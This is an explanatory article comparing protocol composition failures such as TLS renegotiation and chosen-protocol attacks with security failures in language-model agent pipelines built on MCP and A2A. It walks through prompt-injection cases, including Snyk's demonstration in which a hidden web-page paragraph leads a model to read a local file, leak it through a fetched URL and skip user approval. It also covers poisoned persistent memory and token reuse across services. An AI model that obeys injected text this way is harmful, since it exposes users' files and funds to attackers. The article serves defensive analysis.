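# Hidden environmental assumptions in agent pipelines: lessons from protocol composition failures

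## Security proofs, the surroundings they assume, and agent pipelines

An environmental assumption is a condition on a component's surroundings that its security proof or test relies on but the component does not enforce. Anderson (2020) notes in the chapter *Protocols* of *Security Engineering* that a password login assumes the user is typing into the right machine. This assumption was reasonable when office workers used terminals wired straight to the company computer. It is much less reasonable on the web, where phishing pages exploit it.

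Components usually run together, sharing keys, stored state, messages or authority. Engineers call this composition. A composition failure occurs when the combination lacks a security property that each component has alone. Cryptographers have collected such failures since the 1990s from network protocols, the fixed message exchanges that machines use to prove who they are and agree on keys. The same problem arises in agent pipelines, where ordinary software connects one or more language models to tools, memory, credentials and other agents. The people who test the model are often not the people who wrote the tool server or who run the login system.

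### What a proof covers

A proof that a protocol is secure specifies a property, an adversary and an environment. The property might be secrecy (the attacker never learns the value s) or authentication (a client that finishes a run with the server was in fact communicating with the server). The adversary is usually the one Dolev and Yao described in the early 1980s, which controls the network and can read, block, alter, replay and invent messages, but cannot decrypt anything without the key. The environment is everything else around the protocol. *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* (Canetti, Meadows and Syverson, 2002) defines it more broadly, to include the adversary as well: the attacker's goals and abilities, the applications that use the protocol, the functions underneath it such as encryption and random number generation, and other similar protocol runs that might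 interact with it.

Write P for the protocol, φ for the property and E for the class of environments that the proof allows. The theorem then has the form

P ∥ e ⊨ φ, for every environment e in E

where ∥ means "running beside" and ⊨ means "satisfies". Now start a second protocol Q on the same machines. If Q together with the attacker still amounts to an environment in E, then P keeps φ and nobody needs to redo the proof. If Q falls outside E, the theorem no longer applies. P may still have φ, by luck or for some other reason, but the proof gives no ground for believing it.

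Proofs typically let E contain the attacker and any number of further runs of P. Such a proof also covers a neighbouring protocol Q that shares no secret with P, because the attacker could generate his own keys and produce every message of Q himself. It does not cover Q if Q uses one of P's private keys, because Q can then put answers on the network that no attacker in E could have computed.

No security proof can cover every environment because, as Canetti and colleagues remark, an environment that publishes all the secrets breaks any protocol. Each proof therefore holds only for some environments. In practice, it matters whether anyone recorded which ones, and whether the real environment has since changed into one the proof doesn't cover.

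Anderson describes a case from Dutch banking in which the assumed environment had changed. In the early 1980s, organisations such as IBM and Visa developed standards for magnetic-stripe cards. They assumed that the data on the stripe was not secret and that only trustworthy equipment, such as a cash machine or a bank clerk's terminal, would read the cards. Encrypting the PIN therefore seemed enough, and the stripe data could be sent unencrypted. By 1993, card forgery had driven banks to put authentication codes on the stripe, which made its data worth stealing, and many kinds of shops had card readers. An employee at a filling station near Utrecht tapped the line between the card reader and the PC and watched customers enter their PINs, which gave him everything he needed to forge cards. The industry had missed both changes because they happened gradually.

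Formally verified protocols can also fail in ways the proof does not cover. Larry Paulson verified SSL/TLS, the protocol family that secures web connections, with a theorem prover in 1998. By Anderson's count, about one security bug a year has turned up since. The bugs were in features that engineers added later and in implementation details such as timing, not in the basic design that Paulson had checked.

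### Two sound protocols and one key

In *Safely composing security protocols*, Cortier and Delaune (2008) give an example small enough to check by hand. Let S be a server, and write {m}pub(S) for a message m encrypted with S's public key. Anyone can encrypt with this key, but only S can read the result.

In protocol P, a client checks that server S holds the private key. The client picks a fresh random number N and sends {N}pub(S); S decrypts it and sends back N. In protocol Q, a client delivers a secret s to S by sending {s}pub(S), and S sends nothing back.

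Each protocol works when run alone. Only S can recover N, so a correct answer in P shows that S took part. In Q, the client sends the secret only in encrypted form, so an attacker who controls the whole network learns nothing about it. Now suppose the operator, for convenience, uses the same key pair for both protocols.

1. A client sends {s}pub(S) in a run of Q, and the attacker copies it off the network.
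2. The attacker opens a run of P with S and submits {s}pub(S) as if it were a challenge.
3. S decrypts it, finds a string of bits, which is all that P leads it to expect, and returns s in the clear.

S has followed both protocols to the letter, but P acts as a decryption "oracle", meaning that it decrypts messages for anyone who asks. The attack breaks Q but not P, which still proves that S holds the key, so an auditor who examines only P will find nothing wrong with it. In the formula, with the letters exchanged, Q keeps s secret in every environment where nothing else decrypts on request with S's private key, and P violates that condition. Putting the protocol's name inside every encryption would have stopped this attack, and Cortier and Delaune prove a composition theorem for protocols that do this.

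The general result comes from Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner (1998), in *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack*, a paper from an April 1997 workshop. Their attacker designs a new protocol that is very strong when judged alone, but uses the target's key material and interacts with the target in a way that breaks it. Canetti and colleagues, crediting this paper, state that for any cryptographic protocol, someone can construct another that interacts insecurely with it, provided that the two share some secret.

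That leaves open how often it happens by accident. Canetti and colleagues concede that the constructed protocols are not always realistic, though they say Kelsey and colleagues built many that are. In a message that Keromytis (1997) quoted on a cryptography mailing list that month, Kelsey said he had a hard time finding an existing case. Other people at the workshop gave him several.

In Anderson's example, people use their phones to authenticate everything, and an adult website run by criminals asks visitors to prove their age by signing a random challenge. The criminals order gold coins from a dealer in a visitor's name. The dealer sends transaction data for the buyer to sign, and the site passes this to the visitor as the age check. The visitor signs it and is billed for gold that goes to the criminals. Anderson adds that a weakness of this kind entered international standards in the 1990s,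 because an attacker could run the digital signature standard and the authentication standard back to back.

Canetti and colleagues tested whether a protocol can be made so explicit that no other protocol running alongside it could break its security. They used a protocol by Needham and Schroeder, in which a trusted server gives two parties, Alice and Bob, a shared key. In the hardened version, every message states its sender and receiver, the protocol's name, an identifier for the run and its place in the sequence, and an encrypted hash protects these details. The recipient can therefore tell exactly which message it has received.

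They then added an application, a monitoring device of Alice's that proves someone is present by encrypting any challenge it receives under the shared key. The device starts using the key before the protocol has finished. The attacker blocks the message that would bring Bob the key, makes up the text that Bob's reply should contain, and sends it to the device as a challenge. The device encrypts the text, and the attacker sends the result to Alice as Bob's reply. Alice concludes that she has completed a handshake with Bob, although Bob took no part. The hardened protocol had relied on applications not using the key until it finished, and no message format could enforce that.

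### From a request to a payment

Take an assistant that reads a company's mail and pays its invoices. A user types a request to pay this month's suppliers.

The request goes first to the host, an ordinary program that manages the conversation. The host assembles the context window, the single sequence of text that the model reads to produce its next output. It holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and, as the work proceeds, whatever the tools return. The model outputs more text, some of which takes the form of tool calls that the host parses and carries out.

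The pipeline reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. The mailbox and payment providers each run an MCP server, and the host runs a client that talks to both. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, each server receives only the context it needs, while the host keeps the full conversation and controls what passes between servers. A tool call is a request that names the tool and its arguments.

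Since the revision of 28 July 2026, every Model Context Protocol request also carries its own protocol version, client identity and client capabilities. According to the project's release notes, the opening handshake and session identifier have been removed. A server that needs to remember something between calls can issue a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. Such a server now depends on the model's context window to connect one call to the next.

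MCP was originally designed for a single AI application talking to a local server process, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the standard. It is now used well beyond that environment. By July 2026 the project was reporting close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits, although downloads are a poor count of users. Servers on the open internet are now an ordinary part of the design, and such a server has to establish on whose behalf each call is made.

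MCP handles this with OAuth, the web's common framework for delegated access. In Anderson's example, a scheduling site needs to write to a user's Google calendar. Google asks the user for consent, then gives the site an access token for the calendar service. In the invoice assistant, an authorization server issues the token, the host's client attaches it to each call, and the payment server checks it.

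The token is a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. Its use is limited by an audience and a scope. The audience is the service for which the authorization server issued the token, and no other service should accept it. The scope is the set of actions that the token permits. The payment server has to check both itself, as the Agentic AI Foundation stresses in its walk-through of a similar assistant. Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients must name the intended service when they request a token, but this ties the token to its audience only when the authorization server supports the feature. The MCP security requirements state this environmental assumption explicitly, although most such assumptions go unwritten.

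The assistant can also delegate tasks to other agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard. For example, the invoice assistant might ask a bookkeeping agent at another firm to match each invoice to a purchase order. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills and the login methods it accepts. Another agent then sends it a task, whose status changes from submitted to working and then to completed, failed or canceled. Zheng and Zhang (2026) analyzed five agent protocols in *AgentRFC* and found that A2A does not specify the scope of a delegation, require user consent, or require agents to sign their cards.

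The model itself may change while the pipeline is running. A fallback model takes over a request when the preferred one is unavailable, too costly or blocked. It can receive the same context and call the same tools even if no one has tested it with them.

When everything goes well, the model calls the mail tool, which returns the invoices as text. The bookkeeping agent confirms them, the model calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number, and the payment server checks the token and pays.

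### Instructions that arrive by mail

Now suppose that one of the messages comes from a stranger. It contains an ordinary-looking invoice, followed by a line saying that the supplier has changed banks and that all outstanding sums should go to a new account. If the model acts on that line, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The line is in the same context window as the user's request. The host can label the two differently, but no parser enforces the labels, and whether the model follows them depends on its training.

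Zheng and Zhang contrast this with older injection attacks on databases and web pages, in which a deterministic program mistakes data for commands and a programmer can find and fix the faulty rule. The "parser" in this case is a language model, which behaves probabilistically, so a message that fails in ten trials may succeed in the eleventh.

Once the model has acted on the stranger's line, every later check passes. The payment server receives a well-formed call with a genuine token that has the right audience and a scope that includes payments.

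One could ask whether this is a composition failure or just a bad model. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on systems of several agents, offers a test, which is to remove the connection between the parts and see whether the harm persists. The survey leaves out pipelines that amount to one agent, but the test works just as well on one agent with two tools. The stranger's line can do little more than spoil a summary if the agent has no payment tool, and it can't reach the agent at all without the mailbox. The fraudulent payment needs both tools, so it counts as a composition failure. The model's tendency to follow stray instructions is a separate problem, because the model had that weakness before anyone connected it to anything.

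MCP also shows how server and client developers can each assume that the other side will stop hostile messages. In the version that Zheng and Zhang examined, before the July revision, the specification required servers to sanitize tool outputs and advised clients to validate results before passing them to the model. The reference software did neither. It is unclear what sanitizing would mean for a mailbox, because a legitimate invoice may well contain an instruction, such as a request to pay by Friday.

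### Four assumptions

Attacks on network protocols exposed four environmental assumptions that carry over to agent pipelines.

| Assumption | Protocol attack that exposed it | Agent counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Each context holds one session | In the TLS renegotiation attack, a server joined an attacker's opening data to a victim's session | Mail, tool results and the user's request share one context window |
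| Each key serves one protocol | In the chosen-protocol attack, one protocol gives away what another protects under the same key | One service accepts an access token that the user granted for another |
| No weaker legacy peer is reachable | In DROWN, an obsolete SSL server with the same key let attackers decrypt modern TLS traffic | A fallback model or an old endpoint handles the same requests with weaker defences |
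| Negotiation is honest | In POODLE, FREAK and Logjam, an attacker on the network pushed connections down to an old version or to weak keys | An attacker influences which protocol version, tool or model the pipeline selects |

A trial version of the invoice assistant can satisfy all four. It has one user, a test mailbox with mail only from colleagues, one token for one payment service, and one model with a fixed set of tools. The tests are sound, and they pass. Then somebody connects the real mailbox, and somebody else reuses the payment token for the expenses system because that system also accepts it. The operations team adds a cheaper model for busy periods, lets a router choose between the models, and leaves the old payment endpoint running for a customer who has not migrated. None of these changes alters the model, the mail server or the payment server that the team tested, so nobody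 has an obvious reason to run the tests again.

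## One session per context: merged context windows and shared state

Connecting the assistant to the real mailbox breaks the first of the four assumptions, that each context holds one session. A session is a bounded exchange of related messages between identified parties. With the test mailbox, the user, the operator and a few colleagues wrote everything in the assistant's context window, but now anyone who knows the company's address can add to it.

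Web security had the same problem. In November 2009, two engineers, Marsh Ray and Steve Dispensa, showed that a TLS server could treat an attacker's data as the beginning of a customer's request.

### The renegotiation attack

A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and the server normally proves its identity. Everything sent afterward is encrypted. Either side could also renegotiate by starting a second handshake inside the encrypted connection. *On the Security of TLS Renegotiation* (Giesen, Kohlar and Stebila, 2013) lists three uses for this: getting fresh keys, changing cryptographic settings and presenting new credentials. For example, a client could connect anonymously and then present its certificate during renegotiation, which hid its identity from eavesdroppers.

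*Renegotiating TLS* (Ray and Dispensa, 2009) explains that many web servers renegotiated because they asked for a client certificate in some directories but not others. Such a server can't determine whether it needs a certificate until it has read the request, which it has to accept from an unidentified client. It then renegotiates to get the certificate. HTTP has no response code that tells the client to resend the request, so the server applies the new identity to the request it already has. Ray and Dispensa call this the "authentication gap".

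To exploit it, the attacker needs a position on the network between the victim and the server. Rescorla, Ray and colleagues (2010), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension*, describe a form of the attack that goes like this:

1. The victim's browser tries to connect to the server. The attacker intercepts its first handshake message and holds it back.
2. The attacker opens his own TLS connection to the server, completes a handshake and sends some data of his choice. Call this data m₀.
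3. He forwards the victim's handshake message through his own encrypted connection. The server takes it for a request to renegotiate from the client it already knows.
4. He relays the rest of the handshake. The victim and the server now share new keys, which he does not have.
5. The victim sends her request, m₁, along with her login cookie. The attacker can't read it and doesn't need to. The web application on the server receives m₀ followed by m₁ and treats them as one message from one client.

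Giesen and colleagues illustrate this with a pizza order. The attacker's m₀ orders a pizza to his own address and ends mid-line, just after the name of a header the server doesn't recognise. The first line of the victim's m₁ orders a pizza to her address, and the second carries the cookie that identifies her account. When the server joins the two messages, her order becomes part of the attacker's unfinished header line, and the server ignores the whole line. It still reads her cookie on the next line, so it sends the attacker his pizza and charges her account.

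The attacker has learned no key or password. Client certificates do not generally help, because the victim presents her genuine certificate. The handshake looks like an ordinary first handshake to the victim and an ordinary renegotiation to the server, so neither has a reason to reject it. Ray and Dispensa demonstrated attacks of this kind against recent versions of Apache and Microsoft's IIS, two widely used web servers.

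*MS10-049* (2010), the Microsoft Security Response Center's post explaining its patch, says that the vulnerable protocols assume data received after a renegotiation comes from the same client as before. TLS did not guarantee this because the second handshake, though encrypted with the first one's keys, contained nothing that referred to the first.

It is hard to say whose fault that was. Giesen and colleagues consider it, strictly speaking, an attack on the way some applications process their data and not on TLS itself. Ray and Dispensa blame vague specifications of how TLS interacts with the protocols that run on top of it. The mail protocols IMAP and SMTP nearly had a defence, because they require a program to reset some of its state when a client logs in, but no rule required the same reset when TLS renegotiated. Security proofs didn't help because even in 2013, according to Giesen and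 colleagues, full proofs of TLS covered only the core protocol without renegotiation, so they did not apply to a server that allowed it.

### Tying one handshake to the last

Rescorla and colleagues wrote the repair, which the IETF published as RFC 5746 in February 2010. At the end of every handshake, each side sends a check value (12 bytes long in the TLS versions of the time) computed from the handshake messages. Under RFC 5746, both sides store these values. When a client renegotiates, it repeats its stored value in its opening message, and the server answers with both values. In a first handshake, the field for these values is empty.

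In the attack, the victim sends an empty field because, as far as she knows, this is her first handshake. The server expects the field to contain the 12 bytes from the attacker's handshake, so it aborts the handshake. The attacker can't insert the bytes for her, because the check at the end of her handshake would then fail.

This is an example of transcript binding, which ties a key, token or decision to the exact exchange in which it arose. It works here because the victim and the server hold different records of what has happened, and the new field makes them compare those records. The server must support it too. If the server lacks the repair, the client can't tell whether anyone is attacking, because it sees only a single handshake either way. By July 2013, 82% of websites with TLS supported the repair and 9% still allowed insecure renegotiation, according to a survey cited by Giesen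 and colleagues.

Giesen and colleagues proved that the repair gives good protection, though not against the strongest attacker they considered. An attacker who learns the session keys of an earlier phase of the connection can insert data that a later renegotiation will not reveal, because the stored values cover the handshake but not the data that followed it. They proposed adding a fingerprint of that data.

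In 2014, Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues described a more serious problem in *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters*. They got past the repair by combining renegotiation with resumption, which lets a client reconnect using the secret from an old session. The victim first connects willingly to a malicious server, which opens a parallel connection to an honest server and arranges for both connections to have the same master secret. The victim then resumes her session. The shortened handshake relies only on the master secret and includes neither party's identity, according to a draft from the IETF, the standards body. The malicious server can therefore pass the messages along unchanged, and the victim and the honest server end up with identical handshake records. If she then renegotiates with her certificate, the stored values match, and the malicious server can impersonate her to the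 honest server.

The first myth that Bhargavan and colleagues set out to debunk is that the party at the other end of a connection cannot change. Many people believed that RFC 5746 had ruled out such a change, but comparing records catches an attacker only when the records differ.

### One transcript, several authors

A context window joins text from different authors, much as the web application joined m₀ and m₁.

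| Renegotiation attack | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| The attacker's opening data, m₀ | A line in a stranger's email, on a web page or in another agent's reply |
| The victim's request, m₁ | The user's request to pay this month's suppliers |
| The victim's cookie | The access token that the host attaches to a tool call |
| Server software puts m₀ and m₁ into one stream | The host puts all the text into one sequence |
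| The web application handles every byte in the same way | The model can treat any passage as an instruction |
| The victim's account pays for the attacker's pizza | The company's account pays the stranger |

Rescorla and colleagues warn that many TLS libraries pass data to the application as a plain stream of bytes, so the application may be unable to distinguish bytes that arrived before a renegotiation from those that arrived after. An agent's host, by contrast, puts the text into the context window itself and can identify which tool returned each piece. That information helps less once the model has read the whole sequence and produced a tool call, because the call doesn't record which passage prompted it.

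Text from other agents is harder to attribute. If the bookkeeping agent reads a supplier's letter and replies with a summary, the host attributes the whole summary to the bookkeeping agent, although part of the content came from the supplier. According to Yang and colleagues, each exchange can be valid on its own, yet summarizing, translating or delegating can lose information about the content's origin and purpose that a later decision needs.

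The comparison is imperfect. A prompt injection can appear anywhere in the context window, not just before the user's text. It is also easier to carry out, since the attacker can send an email without controlling the network. But it only makes a harmful tool call more likely, whereas the unfinished header works every time against a server that parses requests in the usual way.

The larger difference is that the two parties in the TLS attack have different transcripts, while the agent has a single transcript with several authors. The victim's transcript contains one handshake and one request, and the server's contains two handshakes and a longer request. The agent's model reads exactly what the host assembled, so a check value computed over the transcript would match.

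A check for text the user hasn't seen would flag the genuine invoices and everything else the tools return, along with the stranger's line. The pipeline needs a record of who wrote each passage and what that author is allowed to trigger, which information-flow defences try to preserve.

### Two servers and a web page

*Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), from the research lab of the security company Snyk, demonstrates the problem on a small scale with real software. Snyk connected a chat agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini model to two MCP servers. The fetch server, which Anthropic wrote, retrieves web pages. The Markdown server, a community project, converts web pages and local files into Markdown, a simple text format.

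The attack had three stages:

1. The user asks the agent to fetch a web page, which the attacker controls. The fetch server returns the page, including a paragraph that a browser would not display.
2. The hidden paragraph enters the context window. The model follows it and asks the Markdown server to convert a file stored on the local machine.
3. The contents of the file come back into the window. The model adds them to the end of a web address belonging to the attacker and asks the fetch server to retrieve that address.

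The last stage works because a web request sends the full address to whoever runs the site. A tool for retrieving pages can therefore also send data out, even if its developer never considered that use. The hidden paragraph also contained an instruction to the model not to ask the user for approval.

A tester who checked each server alone would find that both work as intended. The fetch server returns whatever is at the address it receives, including hidden paragraphs, and the Markdown server returns the text of the file at the path it receives. Neither test would involve a page containing a request for a file, because neither server can act on such a request without a model between them.

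Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this case to motivate their models of combined protocols in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, and they ask which component should have prevented it. Preventing it would require a rule that content from the network must not lead to a local file read and an outbound request. The fetch server handles network access, the Markdown server converts files, the host selects the tools, and the user interface may handle consent, but none of them is responsible for the whole rule.

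Snyk's case isn't quite as clean as this suggests, because the Markdown server had its own bug. It did not check the path it received, so it would return any file its process could read, including private login keys. A competent test of that server alone would have caught this. Snyk reported the bug in May 2025 and supplied the fix.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a rule across the components is still needed after such a fix, and this seems right. A server with a path check can refuse files outside a permitted folder, but it still has to read the files inside. An attacker can therefore use the same route to take those files, which may be the ones the user most wants to keep private.

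The Markdown server could also fetch any web address, so going by Snyk's description, it could probably have carried out the whole attack by itself. It could load the attacker's page, read the file and then request an address with the file's contents attached. The danger therefore depends more on which tools return text to the same window, and which tools the model can call after reading it, than on the number of servers.

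Snyk gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. A newer model might ignore the hidden paragraph more often.

Snyk's other demonstration is closer to the renegotiation attack. A developer using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model, downloads a project in which one file contains an encoded instruction. She refers to the file in a prompt, which adds it to the context window. Later she asks for a list of her cloud storage. The model correctly calls the cloud provider's tool but adds an extra command at the end. Cursor asks her to approve the call, which begins the way she would expect, and Snyk thinks most people would click "yes" without much thought. This attack also depended on a bug in the server, which has since been fixed. As in the pizza order, the attacker's text sits in the stream until a legitimate request arrives,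 then takes effect with that request's authority, which here comes from the developer's click instead of the victim's cookie.

### Several users on one server

In both of Snyk's cases, one user's context window mixed text from several sources. Sessions can also merge when a server that handles several users confuses one with another, even if the model makes no mistake.

Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could have let MCP users see data from other organisations, and it took the server offline, according to UpGuard (2025). According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, the exposed data could include project details, discussions and uploaded files, within the limits of each user's permissions. UpGuard found no indication that attackers had exploited the bug or that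 other users had viewed the data. It gives the cause only as an error in Asana's code, so it isn't clear which component mistook one customer for another.

During the cleanup, Asana asked its customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. Fixing its own code could not remove data already in other companies' chat histories. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) reports that Asana also reset every connection to the server, so users had to reconnect by hand.

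A leak in MCP's official TypeScript development kit has a clearer cause. GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), from February, describes two faults, both caused by reusing a program object that should have served only one client.

The first fault arises when clients share a transport, the object that handles the connection. Each MCP request carries an identifier so that the sender can match the answer to the request. Clients choose their own identifiers, so two may well both send a request numbered 1. On a shared transport, these identifiers collide and an answer can go to the wrong client. The second fault arises when a single server object is attached to several transports. Tenable's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and 1.26.0 as fixed.

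Here the one-session assumption was literal, and the code worked as long as each object had one client. A developer who tests a server with a single client will not see a collision, because a well-behaved client doesn't give two open requests the same number. TLS software had a similar weakness. Bhargavan and colleagues note that OpenSSL, a common TLS library, shared its store of client sessions among all connections, even those to different hosts, unless the application divided it up.

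The lesson from TLS applies much better here than it does to the context window. The code that mixed up the clients is deterministic, and it can be changed to match each response to the connection its request came from. A server operator who installs the fixed version can expect the leak to stop.

Until then, misrouted answers expose data and can also spread prompt injections from one customer to another. The host that wrongly receives an answer adds the text to its context window as the result of its own tool call. If the text contains an injected instruction, that instruction reaches a customer who may never have opened anything suspicious.

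### Memory between sessions

Persistent memory merges one user's sessions by storing notes from one conversation and putting them into the context windows of later ones. Yang and colleagues call the general process "state propagation", which includes summaries, plans and histories. They point out that stored state can reintroduce an influence after the original interaction has ended. The same applies to a single agent that reads its own old notes.

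Suppose the invoice assistant reads the stranger's email in March. No payment is due, so it only makes a note that the supplier has a new bank account. In April the user asks it to pay the supplier. The context window now contains the operator's instructions, the user's request, a genuine invoice and the note, but not the stranger's email. Any defence that checks the window for untrusted mail will find nothing, because the note appears to be the assistant's own work.

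Session resumption had a similar flaw. The shortened handshake reused a secret from the earlier session without identifying the parties who had agreed on it, much as the assistant here carries over a claim without identifying the person who made it.

A tester will miss this if every trial starts with an empty memory, or if they run only the March conversation, in which the assistant just writes a plausible note. The test needs at least two sessions, one in which the attacker's text arrives and a later one in which it does not. It should separately count how often the assistant stores the note and how often the note later changes what the assistant does.

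Persistence gives the attacker repeated chances. Let s be the probability that the assistant stores the note, and q the probability that, in any one later session, the assistant retrieves the note and acts on it. If the sessions are independent, the probability that the attack succeeds at least once in n later sessions is

s × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

With s = 1 and q = 0.05, the attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding in a single later session, but about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty. These figures are illustrative, and real sessions are unlikely to be independent, because a model that ignores a note once may well ignore it again in a similar situation. Still, a success rate measured in one follow-up session can make a stored instruction look much less dangerous than it is.

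Removing the note afterwards can be difficult. Deleting the email doesn't delete the note, and by April the assistant may have folded it into a longer summary of the supplier or sent it to the bookkeeping agent, which has its own memory. Yang and colleagues observe that whether anyone can trace, revoke or repair such derived state depends on where the system keeps it and who can change it.

### MCP without sessions

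Until July 2026, an MCP server could give a client a session identifier, which the client's software sent back in a header with each request without involving the model. Under the July revision, whose changes are listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the model carries a handle instead. The payment server might issue one for a half-finished batch of payments.

The main motive was to make busy services much easier to run, since any copy of a server can now answer any request. The Model Context Protocol developers also report that handles work better than state hidden in the connection, because the model can see a handle and pass it from one tool to another.

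The change removes one security risk, because servers no longer treat two calls as related just because they share a protocol session. TLS servers wrongly relied on a similar inference in 2009. The revision also changes how a server requests user input, such as a confirmation, during a call. The server returns a request for input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Since the confirmation arrives with the call it concerns, it should be harder to apply to a different one.

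But the handle now sits in the context window with everything else the model reads. If the invoice assistant's user has two batches open for two subsidiaries, the model might add a payment to the wrong one. The context might also contain an injected instruction to include a handle in a message to another server. If the payment server gives access to anyone who presents the handle, the handle is a bearer token with no audience to limit where it works.

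The payment server can guard against theft of the handle by checking, on every call, that the access token belongs to the user for whom it created the handle. Neither the release notes nor the list of changes requires this check. Even with it, the stranger can still succeed if his email persuades the user's own assistant to add his payment to the batch, because that call arrives with the right handle and the right user's token.

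The revision also makes it more important to keep users on one server separate. According to GitHub's advisory, both faults in the TypeScript kit were most common in stateless deployments, in which the server keeps no session between requests. The kit's developers had fixed those faults months before, but the protocol is now stateless for everyone. Servers must also label several kinds of response, including the files and records a client reads, as "public" or "private" to control whether an intermediary serving many users may keep a copy. If a server mistakenly labels one customer's document "public", the intermediary may store it and give it to the next customer who asks.

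## One key per protocol: access tokens shared between services

Reusing the invoice assistant's payment token for the expenses system breaks the second assumption, that each key serves one protocol. Nobody has stolen or forged anything yet, but a leak at either service now exposes both.

### Two servers under one authorization server

An access token is often a short signed document. The authorization server writes in its own name (the issuer), the user, the audience, the scope and an expiry time, then signs the document. Any service that has the authorization server's public key can verify the signature.

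Let A be the authorization server, P the payment server and E the expenses server. P and E both trust A. Suppose each accepts a token t whenever

A's signature on t is valid ∧ issuer(t) = A ∧ now < expiry(t)

Nothing in this condition refers to the service doing the checking, so P and E accept exactly the same tokens. An attacker can use that as follows:

1. The user connects the assistant to E, and A issues a token for E.
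2. The assistant attaches the token to a call. An attacker who has broken into E, or who can read its debug logs, copies the token.
3. The attacker sends a payment request to P with the copied token attached.
4. P finds a genuine signature, an issuer it trusts and an expiry time an hour away, so it pays.

A scope check at P might prevent this if A grants separately named permissions, such as "submit expenses" and "send payments". The token would still pass the check if both services used the name "write" for their permission, or if the client had requested every permission at once to spare the user a second consent screen.

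If P also checks a fourth condition, audience(t) = P, the first three steps go as before, but P rejects the request in step 4 because the token's audience is E. The attacker can still submit expenses in the user's name, because the token is valid at E. The audience serves the same purpose as the protocol name that Cortier and Delaune put inside every encryption.

Only P can make this check for P. A team that tests P with tokens made for P will get the same results with or without the check, so the team can easily fail to notice that it is missing.

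Many services can depend on one issuer. Smithery puts all the MCP servers it hosts behind a central authorization server, according to *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026). If several servers trust the same issuer and none checks the audience, a token leaked from one will pass the signature, issuer and expiry checks at all the others. The user's security then depends on the weakest server in the group, which may be one they connected once and forgot.

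### Four ways to share a credential

Services and their operators can share credentials in several ways, and an audience check fixes only some of them.

| What they share | What an attacker gains | What the audit log loses |
|---|---|---|
| One token that several services accept | Access to all of those services after a leak at one | Where the token leaked, since the entry shows the usual user and client |
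| A token that a server passes through to a downstream API | Direct access to the API, without the server's own limits | Whether a call went through the server or around it |
| One service account for all users | Everything the account can do, often more than any one user may do | Which user made the request |
| One secret for all customers | A way into every customer's installation | Which customer's copy of the secret the caller had |

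Suppose the payment server forwards the assistant's token to a bank's API instead of obtaining its own. The API then has to accept tokens made for the payment server, so anyone who copies one can call the API directly. If the payment server requires a second approval for large sums and the API does not, calling the API directly bypasses that approval.

Forwarding can also leave a token unchecked, because each side may rely on the other to verify it. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists both tokens forwarded upstream without proper verification and mismatches in the audience field as security faults. In its example of a failed token check, from a public code repository, a mismatched field stopped the server from handling requests. A developer can get rid of that sort of error by turning off the check, and everything then appears to work.

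A server that uses a service account logs in to the database or the bank under its own name, whoever is asking, instead of forwarding the user's token. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that the system behind an MCP server then receives only the server's identity. They examined 6,137 servers and found that 2,846 (46.4%) had missing, cached or reused authorization. When authorization is cached, one user's approval leaves the server authorized for later callers.

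The 46.4% figure also includes servers with no authorization at all, so it can't be read as a count of shared service accounts. Reuse matters less on a laptop where one person runs one agent, but Huang and colleagues observe that several agents and scripts often use the same server, sometimes on the same machine.

A secret shared by all customers usually begins as a default value that the vendor ships with every installation. Anyone who learns it from one installation can use it against the others. A predictable value has much the same effect. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit of internet-facing MCP servers, found that the fixed tokens in its vulnerability reports were often predictable or empty, which made them about as useful as no token.

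### What MCP requires

Authorization is optional in MCP. For servers that use it over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out a procedure that ties each token to one server:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and points to a metadata document that names its authorization server. If the refusal contains no pointer, the client looks for the document at standard addresses on the server.
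2. The client asks the authorization server for a token and gives the MCP server's address in a field called `resource`. RFC 8707, the standard for "resource indicators", defines this field. The client has to include it both when it sends the user to log in and when it collects the token.
3. The authorization server issues a token with that MCP server as the audience.
4. The MCP server checks that the token was meant for it and rejects any other.

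Step 3 is the weak point, because an authorization server that doesn't support the `resource` field may issue a token with no usable audience. An MCP server that follows the rules then has to refuse every token from that authorization server. The MCP server's operator will be under some pressure to relax the audience check.

The rules also ban token passthrough. An MCP server that calls another company's API becomes an OAuth client, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires it to use a separate token from that API's authorization server. The assistant would hold a token for the payment server, and the payment server would hold a different one for the bank, with neither usable in place of the other.

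The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol extended the same idea from user tokens to the credentials that identify the client application. A client must now store these credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them, never use them with a different one, and register again if an MCP server changes its authorization server. Otherwise, an MCP server could change its metadata to point to an attacker's authorization server, and the client might send its old secret there.

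The revision also addresses a "mix-up" attack, in which a client sends one authorization server's code to another. An authorization code is a one-time string that a client exchanges for a token. Suppose the assistant uses an honest authorization server, A, and one that an attacker controls, M. The user starts to log in through M, but M redirects the browser to A, where the user also has an account. The user approves, and A returns a code. The assistant still has M recorded as the server for this login, so it sends A's code to M, and the attacker can then try to redeem it.

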